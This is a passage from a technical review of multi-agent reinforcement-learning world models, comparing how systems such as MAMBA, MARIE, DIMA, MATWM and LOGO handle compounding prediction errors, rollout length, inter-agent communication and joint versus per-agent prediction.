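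Some errors disappear, however. Suppose a wrong prediction for one agent has a 50 per cent chance of being corrected at each later step and does not affect the other agents. There is then an 85 per cent chance that all eight observations are right at step 15, although many of the trajectories will have contained a mistake earlier. An error in a unit's position could plausibly be corrected if the unit soon runs into a wall and stops in the right place anyway. This is much less plausible for an error about a unit's death, because a death changes the rest of the battle.

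The calculation also treats every mistake as equally serious. A small error in the position of a distant ally may not change what any agent should do, but a wrong prediction about whether an attack succeeds can reverse the ranking of two actions. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that prediction accuracy and usefulness for decisions are separate properties.

### Measured errors over 15 steps

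In the MARIE paper, Zhang and colleagues found that MARIE's prediction error grew much more slowly with the number of imagined steps than that of MAMBA, another multi-agent world model. They ran the final policies of both for ten episodes each of 3s_vs_5z, a SMAC scenario in which three agents fight five enemies. They then drew 1,000 random segments from the 20 episodes and measured each model's L1 error per observation dimension, which is the average absolute difference between the imagined and real values.

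Using episodes from both policies makes the comparison fairer, because neither model is tested only on the behaviour it was trained to predict. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to architecture, since MARIE uses a Transformer and MAMBA uses a recurrent network. That is plausible, but the result then provides little evidence about centralisation, because both systems predict each agent separately and give each prediction information about the others.

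Zhang and colleagues also see the lower error as an explanation for MARIE's much higher win rate in this scenario. It may be partly responsible, but they report that performance there was quite sensitive to how they trained the reward prediction. For 3s_vs_5z, they replaced MARIE's usual reward loss with the one MAMBA uses. Observation errors don't measure the accuracy of predicted rewards, and a model can predict positions well while giving the policies misleading rewards.

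Zhang, Li and colleagues tested DIMA, which predicts the global state, on the Ant task from Multi-Agent MuJoCo, in which two agents each control half of a four-legged robot. They drew the robot's imagined poses over 15 steps next to the real ones. DIMA's poses stayed close to the real movement, while those of MARIE and MAMBA became visibly distorted, with clear examples at steps 4 and 12. Pictures of selected trajectories can show that a model has failed, but they are weak evidence of how often or how badly it fails.

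They also measured DIMA's L1 error on 100 segments, this time without the other two systems, to check whether the order in which DIMA receives the agents' actions affects its predictions. The accumulated error was almost the same for three different orders, although the pictures began to differ noticeably at step 12. This is good evidence that the order matters little over about ten steps, but it does not show that DIMA is more accurate than a per-agent model.

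The returns on the same task make the link between accuracy and performance less clear. Average returns were 4,881 for DIMA, 4,471 for MARIE and 1,314 for MAMBA. MARIE predicted distorted poses but scored only 8 per cent below DIMA, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs of either system. MAMBA's predictions were also distorted, and its policy was far worse. Visible errors late in a trajectory may therefore do little harm if the first few steps are accurate enough and the critic is good.

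Neither the poses nor the returns on Ant can separate the effect of centralisation from that of architecture. The measurements also do not test the growth from one agent to eight in the 99 per cent example, because they cover only one scenario with three agents and one task with two.

### Changing the length of the rollout

The simplest remedy is to limit the length of imagined rollouts, which the survey *World Models* (2026) describes as the most widely adopted approach. MAMBA and DIMA both use a fixed 15 steps. A fixed length is easy to implement but doesn't adjust to the model's accuracy. It may be too long at the start of training, when the model has little data, and too short later on. Accuracy can also vary across the state space, so the right length may depend on where the rollout starts.

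Another option is to predict several steps at once. One example in the survey is Diffusion World Model, a single-agent system that generates a whole block of future states and rewards together, which avoids feeding one prediction into the next. It performed 44 per cent better than one-step models on simulated walking and running tasks. Multi-step prediction is harder to combine with the usual training of several policies, because each policy needs the next observation before it can choose its next action.

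Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts*, set the length separately for each of the other agents. In their method, AORPO, every agent learns a model of the environment's dynamics, which takes the joint action as input, and a model of each other agent's policy. They call all the other agents opponents, even when they are teammates. The part of their return bound that comes from model errors is proportional to

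kε_m + (k + 1) Σ εⱼ

where k is the length of the rollout, ε_m the error of the dynamics model, and εⱼ the error of the model for opponent j. The sum runs over all opponents, so a single badly modelled opponent can spoil a long rollout.

AORPO therefore uses the model of opponent j only for the first

nⱼ = ⌊k × εₘᵢₙ/εⱼ⌋

steps, where εₘᵢₙ is the smallest error among the opponent models and the brackets mean rounding down. After that, the program sends the imagined state to the real opponent and asks what it would do. With k = 10 and three opponents whose models have errors of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.10, the models run for 10, 5 and 2 steps. The number of steps times the error is then 0.2 for each opponent, or 0.6 in total, compared with 1.6 if all three models ran for 10 steps. The program has to ask the real opponents for 13 actions instead of 30.

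Zhang, Wang and colleagues report better sample efficiency than the methods they compared against, with similar final performance, in both cooperative and competitive tasks. But their rule depends on relative errors, so the most accurate opponent model always runs for all k steps, even if its predictions are poor. The rule also leaves the dynamics model in use for the whole rollout. Finally, the real opponents must reveal how they would act in imagined situations, which is easy to arrange when one program trains the whole team but not when an opponent has reason to keep its strategy secret.

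### Training local models to work together

Instead of shortening the rollout, Wu and colleagues try to make its predictions fit together better. They begin with a bound of their own on the difference between the real and imagined returns:

rₘₐₓ/(1 − γ)² × [2ε_π + (1 − γ) Σ γᵗεₜ]

Here εₜ is an upper limit on the combined error of the local models at imagined step t, and the sum runs over all steps. This bound adds up the error at each step separately, whereas Janner and colleagues' bound applies the error at the worst step to every step. It therefore accounts for how a prediction affects later errors. Two predictions may be equally accurate now, but if one takes the trajectory into a region where the models are less accurate, the later errors will be larger.

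Their method, MAG, reverses the usual roles by treating the local models as decision-makers and the agents' current policies as their environment. The models share a reward that increases as the total error falls. In Wu and colleagues' example, agent 2's model assigns equal probability to two observations. Under the new policies, one leads to much larger errors later, so the local models should coordinate on the other. Training only on one-step prediction does not encourage this coordination.

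MAG first trains the local models on one-step prediction, and trains another network to score how accurate a prediction is. At each imagined step, it then runs several short rollouts from the current situation and adds up the scores along each one. It keeps only the first prediction from the rollout with the best total, moves forward one step, and repeats. This is a form of planning that chooses between predictions instead of actions.

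MAG, which is built on MAMBA, significantly outperformed it on several StarCraft tasks with little data, and an analysis of the model errors supported the explanation. MAG needs more computing because every imagined step requires several rollouts. It could also introduce bias. If two outcomes are equally common in the real game but the models are less accurate after one of them, MAG may choose the other too often. The policies would then get too little practice with events that are hard to model, which may be the ones they most need to prepare for.

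### Checking the model before training the policies

Agents that learn offline, from a fixed set of recordings, cannot return to the real environment to correct the model. In *Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore assess the model before training policies in it. Their joint model infers a hidden global state from all the agents' observations and actions. Several copies of the model, each with a different random start, represent the remaining uncertainty about how the environment works.

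Their measure, multi-agent posterior information loss (MPIL), is the average difference between the true and predicted probabilities of what follows each recorded situation. The average covers all copies of the model, and the difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. MPIL satisfies

MPIL = prediction loss − unavoidable loss from chance

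where the prediction loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the real outcome. For a fair coin, even a perfect model has a loss of 0.69. A model with a loss of 0.80 therefore has an MPIL of 0.11.

In a real environment, the part of the prediction loss due to chance is unknown, so the program cannot calculate MPIL directly. But that part stays the same between training stages, so a change in the prediction loss equals the change in MPIL. Xiong and colleagues add data in stages and stop once the loss on a fixed validation set has almost stopped changing. This shows that the model has stopped improving, but it may still be inaccurate, since a network too small for the task would also pass the test.

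They prove that the regret, which is how much less the learned policy earns than the best possible one, is at most

2Gₘₐₓ × √(1 − exp(−C × MPIL/(1 − γ)))

where Gₘₐₓ is the largest possible return and C limits how much more often the relevant policies visit any situation than the recordings do. With γ = 0.99 and an MPIL of 0.001, the limit is 0.62 Gₘₐₓ if C = 1 but 1.59 Gₘₐₓ if C = 10. A model can be very accurate on the recordings and still offer almost no guarantee if the new policies choose joint actions that the recordings rarely contain. MPIL itself measures only one-step errors. Their accumulation enters through the factor 1/(1 − γ), so a low value is not a direct test of a 15-step trajectory.

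The experiments used three simulated robots, each divided among several agents, and four kinds of recordings per robot. The method had the highest return in 8 of the 12 combinations and the second highest in the other four. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the change in MPIL and the real regret both levelled off at about 500,000 recorded steps, which supports using the measure to judge whether there is enough data. Models refined in stages also predicted better in general and led to better policies than models trained on the same 500,000 steps all at once. However, the refinement minimises the ordinary prediction loss, so the gain may come from adding the data gradually rather than from the reliability measure.

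### What a short horizon gives up

Stopping an imagined rollout early limits the model's errors but leaves more of the return for the critic to estimate. If an agent earns the same reward at every step and γ = 0.99, the value MARIE uses, rewards after the first 15 steps make up 86 per cent of the return, and rewards after the first 5 make up 95 per cent. DIMA uses γ = 0.95 for the Bi-DexHands tasks, which reduces the share after 15 steps to 46 per cent.

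The critic can learn about distant rewards because one imagined trajectory may start near the place where another ends. Suppose a team retreats to win a battle 60 steps later. Information about the victory has to pass through at least four 15-step trajectories, or at least twelve 5-step ones, to reach the decision to retreat. Each time it passes from one trajectory to another, the critic's error becomes part of the next estimate. The critic may also have to estimate the value of a predicted final state that could never occur in the real environment.

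When agents in a team change their policies, the critic also becomes outdated, but a joint model does not. Replacing the joint model's later predictions with a critic's estimate therefore loses part of the benefit of modelling the agents jointly. If the joint model is accurate, a longer horizon may be worth some additional compounding error. Rare dangers are another reason to look further ahead. *Towards Safe World Models* warns that a short rollout can be useful for training but not show that the agent will stay safe for longer, because consequences beyond the reliable horizon still affect which decision is right.

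Games with hidden information may not allow short branches from recorded states, because the hidden cards in those states reflect old strategies. NashDreamer avoids this problem by imagining whole games, but its imagined horizon then depends on the length of the game, a dependence that Janner and colleagues introduced branching to remove. If a model makes one prediction for each of two players at every step, and each prediction independently has a 99 per cent chance of being right, it completes a 50-step game without an error only about 37 per cent of the time. NashDreamer could start mid-game if it first redrew the hidden cards to match the current strategies. It would then need a reliable estimate of how likely each hand is under those strategies, and errors in that estimate would affect every imagined trajectory from the first step.

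## Per-agent models that exchange information

A per-agent model can predict more accurately if it receives information about the other agents. In the StarCraft example, an enemy dies only if two agents shoot it at the same step. Agent 1's model is missing only whether agent 2 is shooting, which can be sent in one bit. The exact actions of seven teammates, each choosing from 14 possible actions, fit into 27 bits.

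A summary eⁱₜ is complete if it lets agent i's model predict as well as it could with the whole team's information:

p(oⁱₜ₊₁ | τⁱₜ, aⁱₜ, eⁱₜ) = p(oⁱₜ₊₁ | **τ**ₜ, **a**ₜ)

where **τ**ₜ contains all agents' histories and **a**ₜ is the joint action. Such a summary also keeps the model from going out of date. But nobody knows in advance what it should contain, so the program has to learn it.

Some systems pass summaries between the agents' models at every step. Others use the team's data only to train each model, and still others make local predictions and then combine them.

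### MAMBA's messages

Egorov and Shpilman gave each agent in MAMBA a recurrent model like DreamerV2's, but with a memory update that uses the whole team's latent states **z** and actions **a**:

hⁱₜ = f(hⁱₜ₋₁, **z**ₜ₋₁, **a**ₜ₋₁)

The other parts are local. The posterior uses only the agent's own observation, and the networks that predict its observation, its reward and the end of the episode take only hⁱₜ and zⁱₜ as input.

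Before each memory update, a three-layer Transformer called the communication block takes in each agent's latent state and action as a pair. For each agent, its attention layers compute a weighted average of the team's information, with larger weights for the teammates that matter more to that agent. The block outputs one vector per agent, which enters that agent's memory. Attention accepts lists of any length, so the design works for any number of agents.

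When the agents act, each one broadcasts its latent state in a 160-bit message. The messages describe the previous step, so if one agent first sees an enemy at step t, the others can't use that information until step t + 1. In imagination, the model's predicted latent states replace the messages.

The agents still need these messages after training, because the policy takes hⁱₜ as input. Egorov and Shpilman did not test the effect of late or lost messages.

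Most communication methods learn what to send from the reward. MAMBA learns it from prediction, an approach that Egorov and Shpilman call "reward-agnostic communication". They argue that this produces an unbiased description of each agent's situation, because the agents cannot adapt the messages to their own purposes. They rule out using the messages when agents have conflicting interests, because a competitor would also receive true information.

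Learning to communicate from rewards seems to take more data. In the three-agent scenario 3m, two model-free communication methods, CommNet and G2A, won 14 and 8 per cent of games after 100,000 steps. MAPPO won 64 per cent and MAMBA 91 per cent. MAMBA also trained on imagined experience, so how it learns its messages is not the only reason for its lead over CommNet and G2A.

MAMBA's objective for tying each latent state to its own agent's last action is

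L_info = −ln p(aⁱₜ₋₁ | hⁱₜ, zⁱₜ)

A small network predicts the action from the agent's memory and latent state. Its loss falls from 1.39 to 0.11 as the probability it assigns to the correct action rises from 0.25 to 0.9. Reducing this loss is meant to make the agents' separate predictions more consistent.

MAMBA also handles agents that leave early, such as units that die during a battle. It moves them to an absorbing state, which gives no reward and never changes, so the other agents' models can account for their absence. This state has no real observation, so the model learns it only by predicting that the reward and the discount factor are both zero.

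Egorov and Shpilman removed four components of MAMBA one at a time in Flatland with five trains, using three random seeds. Learning suffered greatly without L_info or without dropout, which randomly switches off 10 per cent of the communication block's units during training to prevent overfitting. Removing the position markers that distinguish the agents made little difference, as did removing the unequal weighting of prior and posterior inherited from DreamerV2. The effect of dropout suggests that a network that receives the whole team's information can easily learn accidental patterns when data are scarce. None of these tests removed the messages, so they do not show how much communication contributes.

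### MARIE's summary vectors

In MARIE, Zhang and colleagues replaced the messages with summaries that the agents need only during training. An encoder first turns each observation into 16 tokens from a 512-entry codebook that all agents share. Each token carries 9 bits, so an observation takes 144 bits, slightly less than a MAMBA message. A decoder can turn the tokens back into an approximate observation.

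To test this compression, Zhang and colleagues built a version that gives every number in the observation its own token. The two versions performed about equally well in 2s_vs_1sc, where an observation has close to 16 numbers anyway. With longer observations, as in 3s_vs_4z, the uncompressed version learned much more slowly. Both versions ran for the same amount of time rather than the same number of real steps, so part of the difference may come from the time needed to process more tokens.

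A network called a Perceiver then produces the summaries. It has one learned query for each agent, and each query attends to all the agents' observation and action tokens from the current step to produce one vector. A two-layer Transformer inside the Perceiver passes information between these vectors. Each resulting summary goes into its agent's sequence directly after the action.

The Perceiver has no memory of earlier steps, but the shared Transformer that makes the local predictions keeps the earlier summaries in its sequence, so it can combine information about the team over time. For each agent, the Transformer predicts a reward, whether the episode ends, and the next 16 tokens.

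Zhang and colleagues also examined what the queries attended to in a scenario with five agents. In one attention head, each agent's query attended to different tokens, while in another, all the queries attended to nearly the same ones. This fits the idea that a summary mixes information for one agent with information that all agents need, but attention patterns from two selected heads are weak evidence of what the summaries contain.

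The Perceiver and the Transformer train together on a single loss, which for one agent is

L = −Σₜ [ln p(rₜ) + ln p(γₜ) + Σₖ ln p(xₜ₊₁,ₖ)]

Here rₜ is the recorded reward, γₜ indicates whether the episode continued, and xₜ₊₁,ₖ is the k-th token of the agent's next observation. The summary is trained only through its effect on the accuracy of the local predictions, because the loss contains no target for it.

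MARIE's agents act without the Transformer and the Perceiver, but each agent still passes its real observation through the encoder and decoder so that its policy receives the same kind of approximate observation as in training. In most scenarios, the policy also receives the last five observations as a short memory. A MAMBA agent can keep information for longer in hⁱₜ and can learn about events that only its teammates have seen. MARIE's policies lack this information, but its agents can act independently.

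### Removing the summaries

Zhang and colleagues also trained MARIE without the Perceiver. Performance was about the same in 3s_vs_3z, which has three agents, but the win rate dropped notably in scenarios with more agents. They explain that the three agents' observations hardly depend on one another, whereas in larger teams this dependence becomes dominant and the Transformer can no longer predict accurately from local information.

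This is the most direct evidence that per-agent models benefit from information about the team when they make predictions. However, the scenarios differed in the types of units and enemies as well as in team size. Removing the Perceiver also makes the model smaller. A stricter comparison would keep the Perceiver but give it only the agent's own tokens, which would separate the benefit of the team's information from that of a larger network.

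### MAZero's search

MAZero also gives each local model a summary of the team, but it can use the model to plan while the agents act. It extends MuZero, a single-agent system that learns a model and plans with it using Monte Carlo tree search. The search simulates several sequences of actions, runs more simulations of the promising ones, and uses the results to choose the next action. With a team, each branch has to specify a joint action.

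*Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* says that MAZero needs a lot of computation and scales poorly with more agents or larger action spaces. It also misleadingly describes the tree search as a replacement for a neural world model, when the search runs on the predictions of MAZero's own neural networks. MARIE uses its model only to train the policies, whereas searching with MAZero adds computation to every real decision. MAZero's agents can skip the search and act on their policies alone, but they then lose the benefit of looking ahead.

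### MATWM's teammate predictor

MATWM's teammate predictor is a separate Transformer that uses only an agent's own latent states. The training data contain the teammates' real actions, so the predictor has a direct target:

L_team = −Σⱼ ln p̂ⱼ(aʲₜ)

The sum runs over the teammates j, and p̂ⱼ(aʲₜ) is the probability that the predictor assigned to the action teammate j took. If the predictor assigned probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 to two teammates' actions, the loss is 0.36 + 1.61 = 1.97. The program does not use this loss to update the encoder that produces the latent states, because the noisy actions of untrained teammates could make the encoder worse.

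The policy and critic receive the predicted probabilities along with the agent's latent state and memory. An agent could therefore learn to hold its fire until a teammate is likely to shoot at the same enemy.

MATWM imagines a separate trajectory for each agent. The MATWM paper argues against a joint trajectory because the agents might learn to rely on information that they will not have when they act, and because memory use would grow too quickly with team size. But separate trajectories diverge, which makes a centralised critic impractical. For example, agent 2 might attack an enemy that is already dead in agent 1's trajectory, where the attack would be impossible. The teammate predictor avoids this conflict by estimating what agent 2 would do in the situation that agent 1 imagines.

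The table shows the effects of removing the predictor and of removing MATWM's renumbering of the agents' actions. The first three rows are percentage win rates in SMAC, and the others are average rewards in environments with image observations.

| Environment | Complete MATWM | Without teammate predictor | Without renumbered actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 83.0 | 65.0 | 84.0 |
| 8m | 65.0 | 0.0 | 63.0 |
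| so_many_baneling | 74.0 | 0.0 | 70.0 |
| Cooperative Pong | 54.5 | 56.3 | 38.4 |
| Pistonball | 92.6 | 90.3 | 88.4 |
| Externality Mushrooms: Dense | 146.8 | 130.0 | 135.7 |
| Pure Coordination in the matrix: Repeated | 6.8 | 5.9 | 6.5 |

The MATWM paper concludes that modelling teammates' actions significantly improves cooperation in tightly connected tasks, but this makes the two zeros hard to explain. QMIX, a model-free method without a teammate predictor, won 60 per cent of games in 8m and 40 per cent in so_many_baneling with the same 50,000 real steps, so a policy can win without explicitly predicting its teammates' actions. The predictor also gives an acting agent no new information, because it uses only latent states that already feed the agent's memory. It may make that information easier for the policy and critic to use, but the fall to zero suggests that removing the predictor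 also disrupted MATWM's training in some other way.

The benefit also does not depend simply on the number of agents. Pistonball has 20, but removing the predictor lowered the average reward by only 2.3 points. In Cooperative Pong, where each player mainly has to follow the ball, the predictor did not help. Renumbering the actions mattered most in that game, probably because both players see the whole board and an agent cannot tell from the image which paddle it controls. However, scores varied widely between training runs, so the size of that effect is uncertain.

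### Sharing training data under a bandwidth limit

Agents can also help one another by exchanging training data. *Efficient Information Sharing for Training Decentralized Multi-Agent World Models* (Zeng and Zhang, 2025) gives each agent its own DreamerV2 model and studies which data the agents should send when they cannot send everything. Each memory update uses only the agent's own latent state and action, so the agents can act without exchanging messages.

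In one version of the method, agents share real experience by sending an observation, their action, the reward, the available actions and whether the episode ended. The receivers use this to train their models' dynamics and their predictors of rewards, episode ends and available actions. Each agent trains the networks that reconstruct observations and actions only on its own experience, which is meant to keep them accurate for its point of view.

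In the other version, agents share imagined 15-step trajectories, which the receivers use to train their actors and critics. These trajectories contain latent states from the sender's model. Since each agent trains its model separately, the same latent state could represent different situations in the sender's and receiver's models. Zeng and Zhang do not examine whether this causes problems.

The agents send only data with unusually large losses. For real experience, the program calculates four losses: those for the available actions, the end of the episode and the reward, and the difference between the prior and the posterior. It adjusts each for its recent average and spread, and takes the largest as the score L. An agent sends the experience if

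L ≥ μ + cσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the score over the last 1,500 samples. The constant c comes from the bandwidth limit β, the share of data that the agent may send. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a limit of 5 per cent would require c = 1.64, and 1 per cent would require c = 2.33. At 1 per cent, an agent would send about 1,000 of every 100,000 experiences. Real losses may not follow a normal distribution, so the amount sent can differ from the target. For imagined trajectories, the score is the critic's loss alone.

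Zeng and Zhang compared both versions with independent agents and with a baseline they call centralised training, in which all agents share one model, one policy and one replay buffer. Despite its name, this baseline also predicts locally, because each prediction uses only one agent's latent state and action. The comparison therefore tests the effect of sharing data and network weights, not of joint prediction.

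Without a bandwidth limit, both versions beat independent training in all four SMAC scenarios tested, which had two to five agents. The fully shared baseline beat both versions in the two scenarios with two agents, but did worse than both in the other two. Zeng and Zhang suggest that a shared policy may make all the agents attack or retreat at once, but they do not test this.

They then tried limits of 1, 5, 10 and 50 per cent in 2s_vs_1sc and 3m. Limits of 1 to 5 per cent gave the best results, which were comparable to or better than those from sharing everything, so the limit did little or no harm in these small teams. It is less clear how much worse the agents perform than the fully shared baseline, because Zeng and Zhang rank the baseline below both versions in 3m when there is no limit, but describe it as the best method when discussing the bandwidth tests. Sharing both real and imagined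 data brought no significant further gain in 2s_vs_1sc.

Sending only surprising data could also distort the receivers' models. Suppose a shot hits 80 per cent of the time, and an agent has recorded 80 hits and 20 misses. A teammate with the same record, allowed to send only 5 per cent of it, might send five misses and no hits, because misses are more surprising. The agent's estimate of the hit rate would then fall to 76 per cent (80/105), or to 59 per cent (80/135) with seven such teammates. The effect may be weaker in practice, because rare outcomes are not the only source of loss, but it could become important in teams larger than the ones Zeng and Zhang tested.

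### Building a global prediction from local ones

Sijia Li, Xinran Li and colleagues (2026), in *Puzzle it Out*, predict each agent's next observation first and then combine the predictions into a global state. Their system, LOGO (local-to-global), learns offline from a fixed set of recordings. It makes each prediction in two stages:

- local prediction: ôⁱₜ₊₁ = E(oⁱₜ, aⁱₜ, sₜ)
- combination: (s′ₜ₊₁, r′ₜ) = D(ô¹ₜ₊₁, …, ôⁿₜ₊₁)

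E is the local network and D the decoder that puts the local predictions together. E also receives the current global state sₜ, so LOGO's predictions are less local than the name suggests. The recordings contain the true next state and reward, which gives the decoder a direct target:

‖(sₜ₊₁, rₜ) − D(ô¹ₜ₊₁, …, ôⁿₜ₊₁)‖²

Li and colleagues argue that local observations are easier to predict than the global state because they have fewer dimensions.

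However, each local prediction leaves out the teammates' current actions, so it can only average over their recorded behaviour. The decoder can correct this only if the local predictions contain some information about the agents' actions. LOGO encourages this by training another network to recover each agent's observation and action from its predicted next observation, much as MAMBA's L_info does for latent states. Averages over recorded behaviour may also be misleading when the new policies coordinate differently from those that produced the recordings.

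LOGO also estimates how far to trust each imagined step. An additional network predicts the next state directly, and the program measures how much this prediction, ŝₜ₊₁, differs from the combined one:

u = ‖ŝₜ₊₁ − s′ₜ₊₁‖

During policy training, the program draws each imagined step with a probability proportional to exp(C − u), where C is a constant and u is the disagreement between the two predictions. C − u cannot fall below zero, so even the least reliable steps keep some weight. With C = 3, a step with a disagreement of 0.5 is about 4.5 times as likely to be drawn as one with a disagreement of 2. The method cannot detect errors that both predictions share, which are a real possibility because both networks learn from the same recordings.

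The usual alternative is to train several models and measure how much their predictions differ. LOGO generated trajectories in about a fifth to a quarter of the time such an ensemble needed. Li and colleagues also found that their weighted sampling led to returns 10 to 15 per cent higher on three simulated robots than the common practice of subtracting a penalty from uncertain rewards.

An inaccurate model can be worse than none in offline learning. On expert recordings of a SMAC scenario with six agents, a model-free method called MACQL achieved a return of 16.8. Adding imagined data from MAMBA lowered this to 15.6, while adding imagined data from LOGO raised it to 19.1. On medium-quality recordings of the same scenario, policies trained with 10-step imagined trajectories achieved similar returns, 18.5 with LOGO and 18.1 with MAMBA. With 20-step trajectories, the return was 18.6 with LOGO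 but fell to 16.0 with MAMBA.

These comparisons favour LOGO because MAMBA was designed to correct its model with new experience, which offline learning does not allow. LOGO also receives the global state and gives less weight to doubtful predictions, so its advantage over MAMBA cannot be attributed to the two-stage design alone. In a more relevant test, Li and colleagues used LOGO's local architecture to predict the global state directly. They found this clearly less accurate than predicting observations first, but they show the difference only in two-dimensional plots of states from one scenario.

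### The objection to local prediction

In the DIMA paper, Zhang, Li and colleagues raise two objections to systems such as MAMBA and MARIE. First, these systems predict each agent's observations separately, although the environment's dynamics apply to a single global state, and this mismatch could limit their accuracy. Second, the modules that combine the agents' information have no explicit training signal, which makes them harder to train.

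The policies act only on observations, so a model that perfectly predicted all the agents' observations and rewards from their joint history would be as good for training as the real environment, even without predicting the state. In practice, the model may not have enough of that history. MARIE's Transformer covers at most 15 steps, and its imagined trajectories start from recorded observations instead of a full history of the episode. An enemy that left every agent's view some time ago could therefore be missing from the model's input.

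A more serious problem is that MARIE samples the agents' next observations separately. Its joint prediction is the product

p(o¹ₜ₊₁ | τ¹ₜ, a¹ₜ, e¹ₜ) × … × p(oⁿₜ₊₁ | τⁿₜ, aⁿₜ, eⁿₜ)

Sampling each agent's observation separately is correct only if the observations are independent given the models' inputs. Complete summaries of the team's actions and histories prevent contradictions when those actions and histories determine the outcome. If chance decides whether an enemy dies, one agent's model can still sample that it dies while another's samples that it survives.

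Simulated robots are mostly of the second kind, because their physics involves little randomness. Separate predictions can still disagree if they are slightly inaccurate, for example by placing the same body part in two positions. This may help explain why DIMA outperforms MARIE on Multi-Agent MuJoCo. However, the evidence on MARIE is mixed. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that it did no better than model-free methods on some versions of HalfCheetah, whereas Zhang and colleagues report in the 2025 journal version of the MARIE paper that it outperformed strong model-free methods in SMAC and Multi-Agent MuJoCo.

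The objection about the training signal is accurate in that MARIE's loss contains no target for the summaries. But the Perceiver still learns from the errors in the local predictions, as any intermediate layer of a neural network does. The win rate drops without the Perceiver, which suggests that it learns something useful this way. This ablation doesn't test whether a direct target would work better, because it removes the Perceiver.

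The results from MAMBA and LOGO give the objection some indirect support. MAMBA learned much worse without L_info, an additional training signal for the latent states that agents send to one another. LOGO, which gives its decoder a direct target, predicted the next reward with an average error of 0.005, compared with 0.067 for MAMBA. However, LOGO got more accurate results by predicting observations first, which counts against the claim that local prediction is itself the problem.

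DIMA's own ablation compares two joint models, so it does not settle either question. A more direct test of the training signal would be to add a decoder to MARIE, trained to reconstruct the recorded global state from the summaries. DIMA already needs such recordings, so both systems would learn from the same information. If the new target closed most of the gap to DIMA, the missing training signal would be the likelier cause. If the gap remained, separate prediction would be a more likely cause, though the difference in network architectures could also explain it.

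## Joint models that take in one agent's action at a time

A joint model can take in the agents' actions one at a time, narrowing its prediction of what happens next with each one. In the StarCraft example, where an enemy dies only if two agents shoot it, suppose each agent independently fires 70 per cent of the time. Before the model receives either action, its best estimate of the probability that the enemy dies is 0.49. If it receives the information that agent 1 is firing, the estimate rises to 0.7, and if it then receives the same information about agent 2, the estimate rises to 1.

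DIMA makes one prediction of the global state and refines it with each agent's action. SeqWM predicts the agents' next states one after another, conditioning each agent's model on information about the agents before it.

### Diffusion models

DIMA is a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image and video generators. To train one, the program takes a real example x, adds random noise and asks a network D, the denoiser, to recover the original. The training loss is

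L = E‖D(x + σε; σ) − x‖²

where σ is the strength of the noise, ε is a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and E is the average over many examples. The double bars with the square stand for the sum of squared differences. If the input is very noisy, the denoiser can do no better than return the average of all the examples that might have produced it. With less noise, fewer examples are plausible and the estimate becomes sharper.

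To generate something new, the program starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. At each step it calls the denoiser and moves the sample towards the estimate:

x_new = D(x; σ) + (σ_new/σ) × (x − D(x; σ))

If the noise level falls from 5 to 1, a fifth of the difference between the sample and the estimate remains. In the last step, σ_new is zero, so the sample becomes the estimate.

A diffusion world model generates the next state by denoising, conditioned on the current state and the actions. A team's model would normally receive the whole joint action at every denoising step. *Solaris* (2026), a video model of Minecraft, does this and denoises all the players' views together.

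### How DIMA refines one prediction

Zhang, Li and colleagues instead give each denoising step a single agent's action. Let s be the current state and s′⁽ᵏ⁾ the next state with noise of level k, so that s′⁽ⁿ⁾ is almost pure noise and s′⁽⁰⁾ is the clean next state. With n agents, DIMA assumes that

P(s′⁽⁰⁾, …, s′⁽ⁿ⁾ | s, a¹, …, aⁿ) = p(s′⁽ⁿ⁾) × p(s′⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ | s′⁽ⁿ⁾, aⁿ, s) × … × p(s′⁽⁰⁾ | s′⁽¹⁾, a¹, s)

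The first factor is the distribution of the initial noise. Each of the others gives the probability of a cleaner version of the next state, given the noisier version, one agent's action and the current state. Zhang, Li and colleagues assume that the environment's dynamics factor in this way and derive their training objective from that assumption.

The loss is

L(θ) = E‖D_θ(s′ + σε; σ, s, aᵏ) − s′‖²

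where θ stands for the network's weights, s′ is the recorded next state, and k is an agent that the program picks at random for each training example. It also draws σ at random, with half the values below 0.67. The denoiser receives the two previous states and joint actions as well, but only one agent's current action.

Suppose three robots stand at position 0 and each moves to +1 or −1. In the training data, each robot goes forwards half the time, independently of the others. Robots 1 and 3 now move forwards and robot 2 moves back, so the correct next state is (1, −1, 1). The table follows an ideal denoiser through one prediction, with noise levels chosen for illustration:

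| Stage | Noise level | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 5 | −4.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| After agent 3's action (forwards) | 1 | −0.93 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| After agent 2's action (back) | 0.3 | −0.79 | −0.49 | 0.94 |
| After agent 1's action (forwards) | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first step, the denoiser can predict where robot 3 will be but has almost no information about the other two. Robot 1 stays on the wrong side until the last step, when the denoiser receives robot 1's action. By then the denoiser no longer receives robot 3's action, and it places robot 3 correctly only because the partly denoised state still indicates +1.

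That information can get lost. If robot 3's initial value had been −8, it would have reached −0.8 after the first step, and the later steps would have settled on −1. With these noise levels, this would happen in about 21 per cent of predictions. Removing more noise in the first step, or using robot 3's action again later, would make the mistake less common.

Once the next state is complete, a separate decoder turns it into the observations that the policies need. A Transformer predicts the reward and the end of the episode from the sequence of states and full joint actions.

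### Why the order should not matter

DIMA takes in the agents' actions in an order, although in the real environment all the agents act at the same time. The same joint action should therefore lead to the same prediction in any order. Training doesn't need to go through every possible order (720 for six agents), because each term of the loss contains one agent's action. Averaging over all orders is therefore equivalent to pairing a random agent with a random noise level. This teaches the denoiser to use every agent's action at every stage.

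This training does not guarantee that two orders of the same agents' actions give the same result, because the loss has no term that compares them. The results will match only if the noisy state preserves what the earlier actions contributed.

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested three orders on Ant with two agents and four denoising steps, so each agent's action entered twice. The orders were 1-1-2-2, 2-2-1-1 and 2-1-1-2. The average errors were nearly the same, and the order made little difference for about ten imagined steps.

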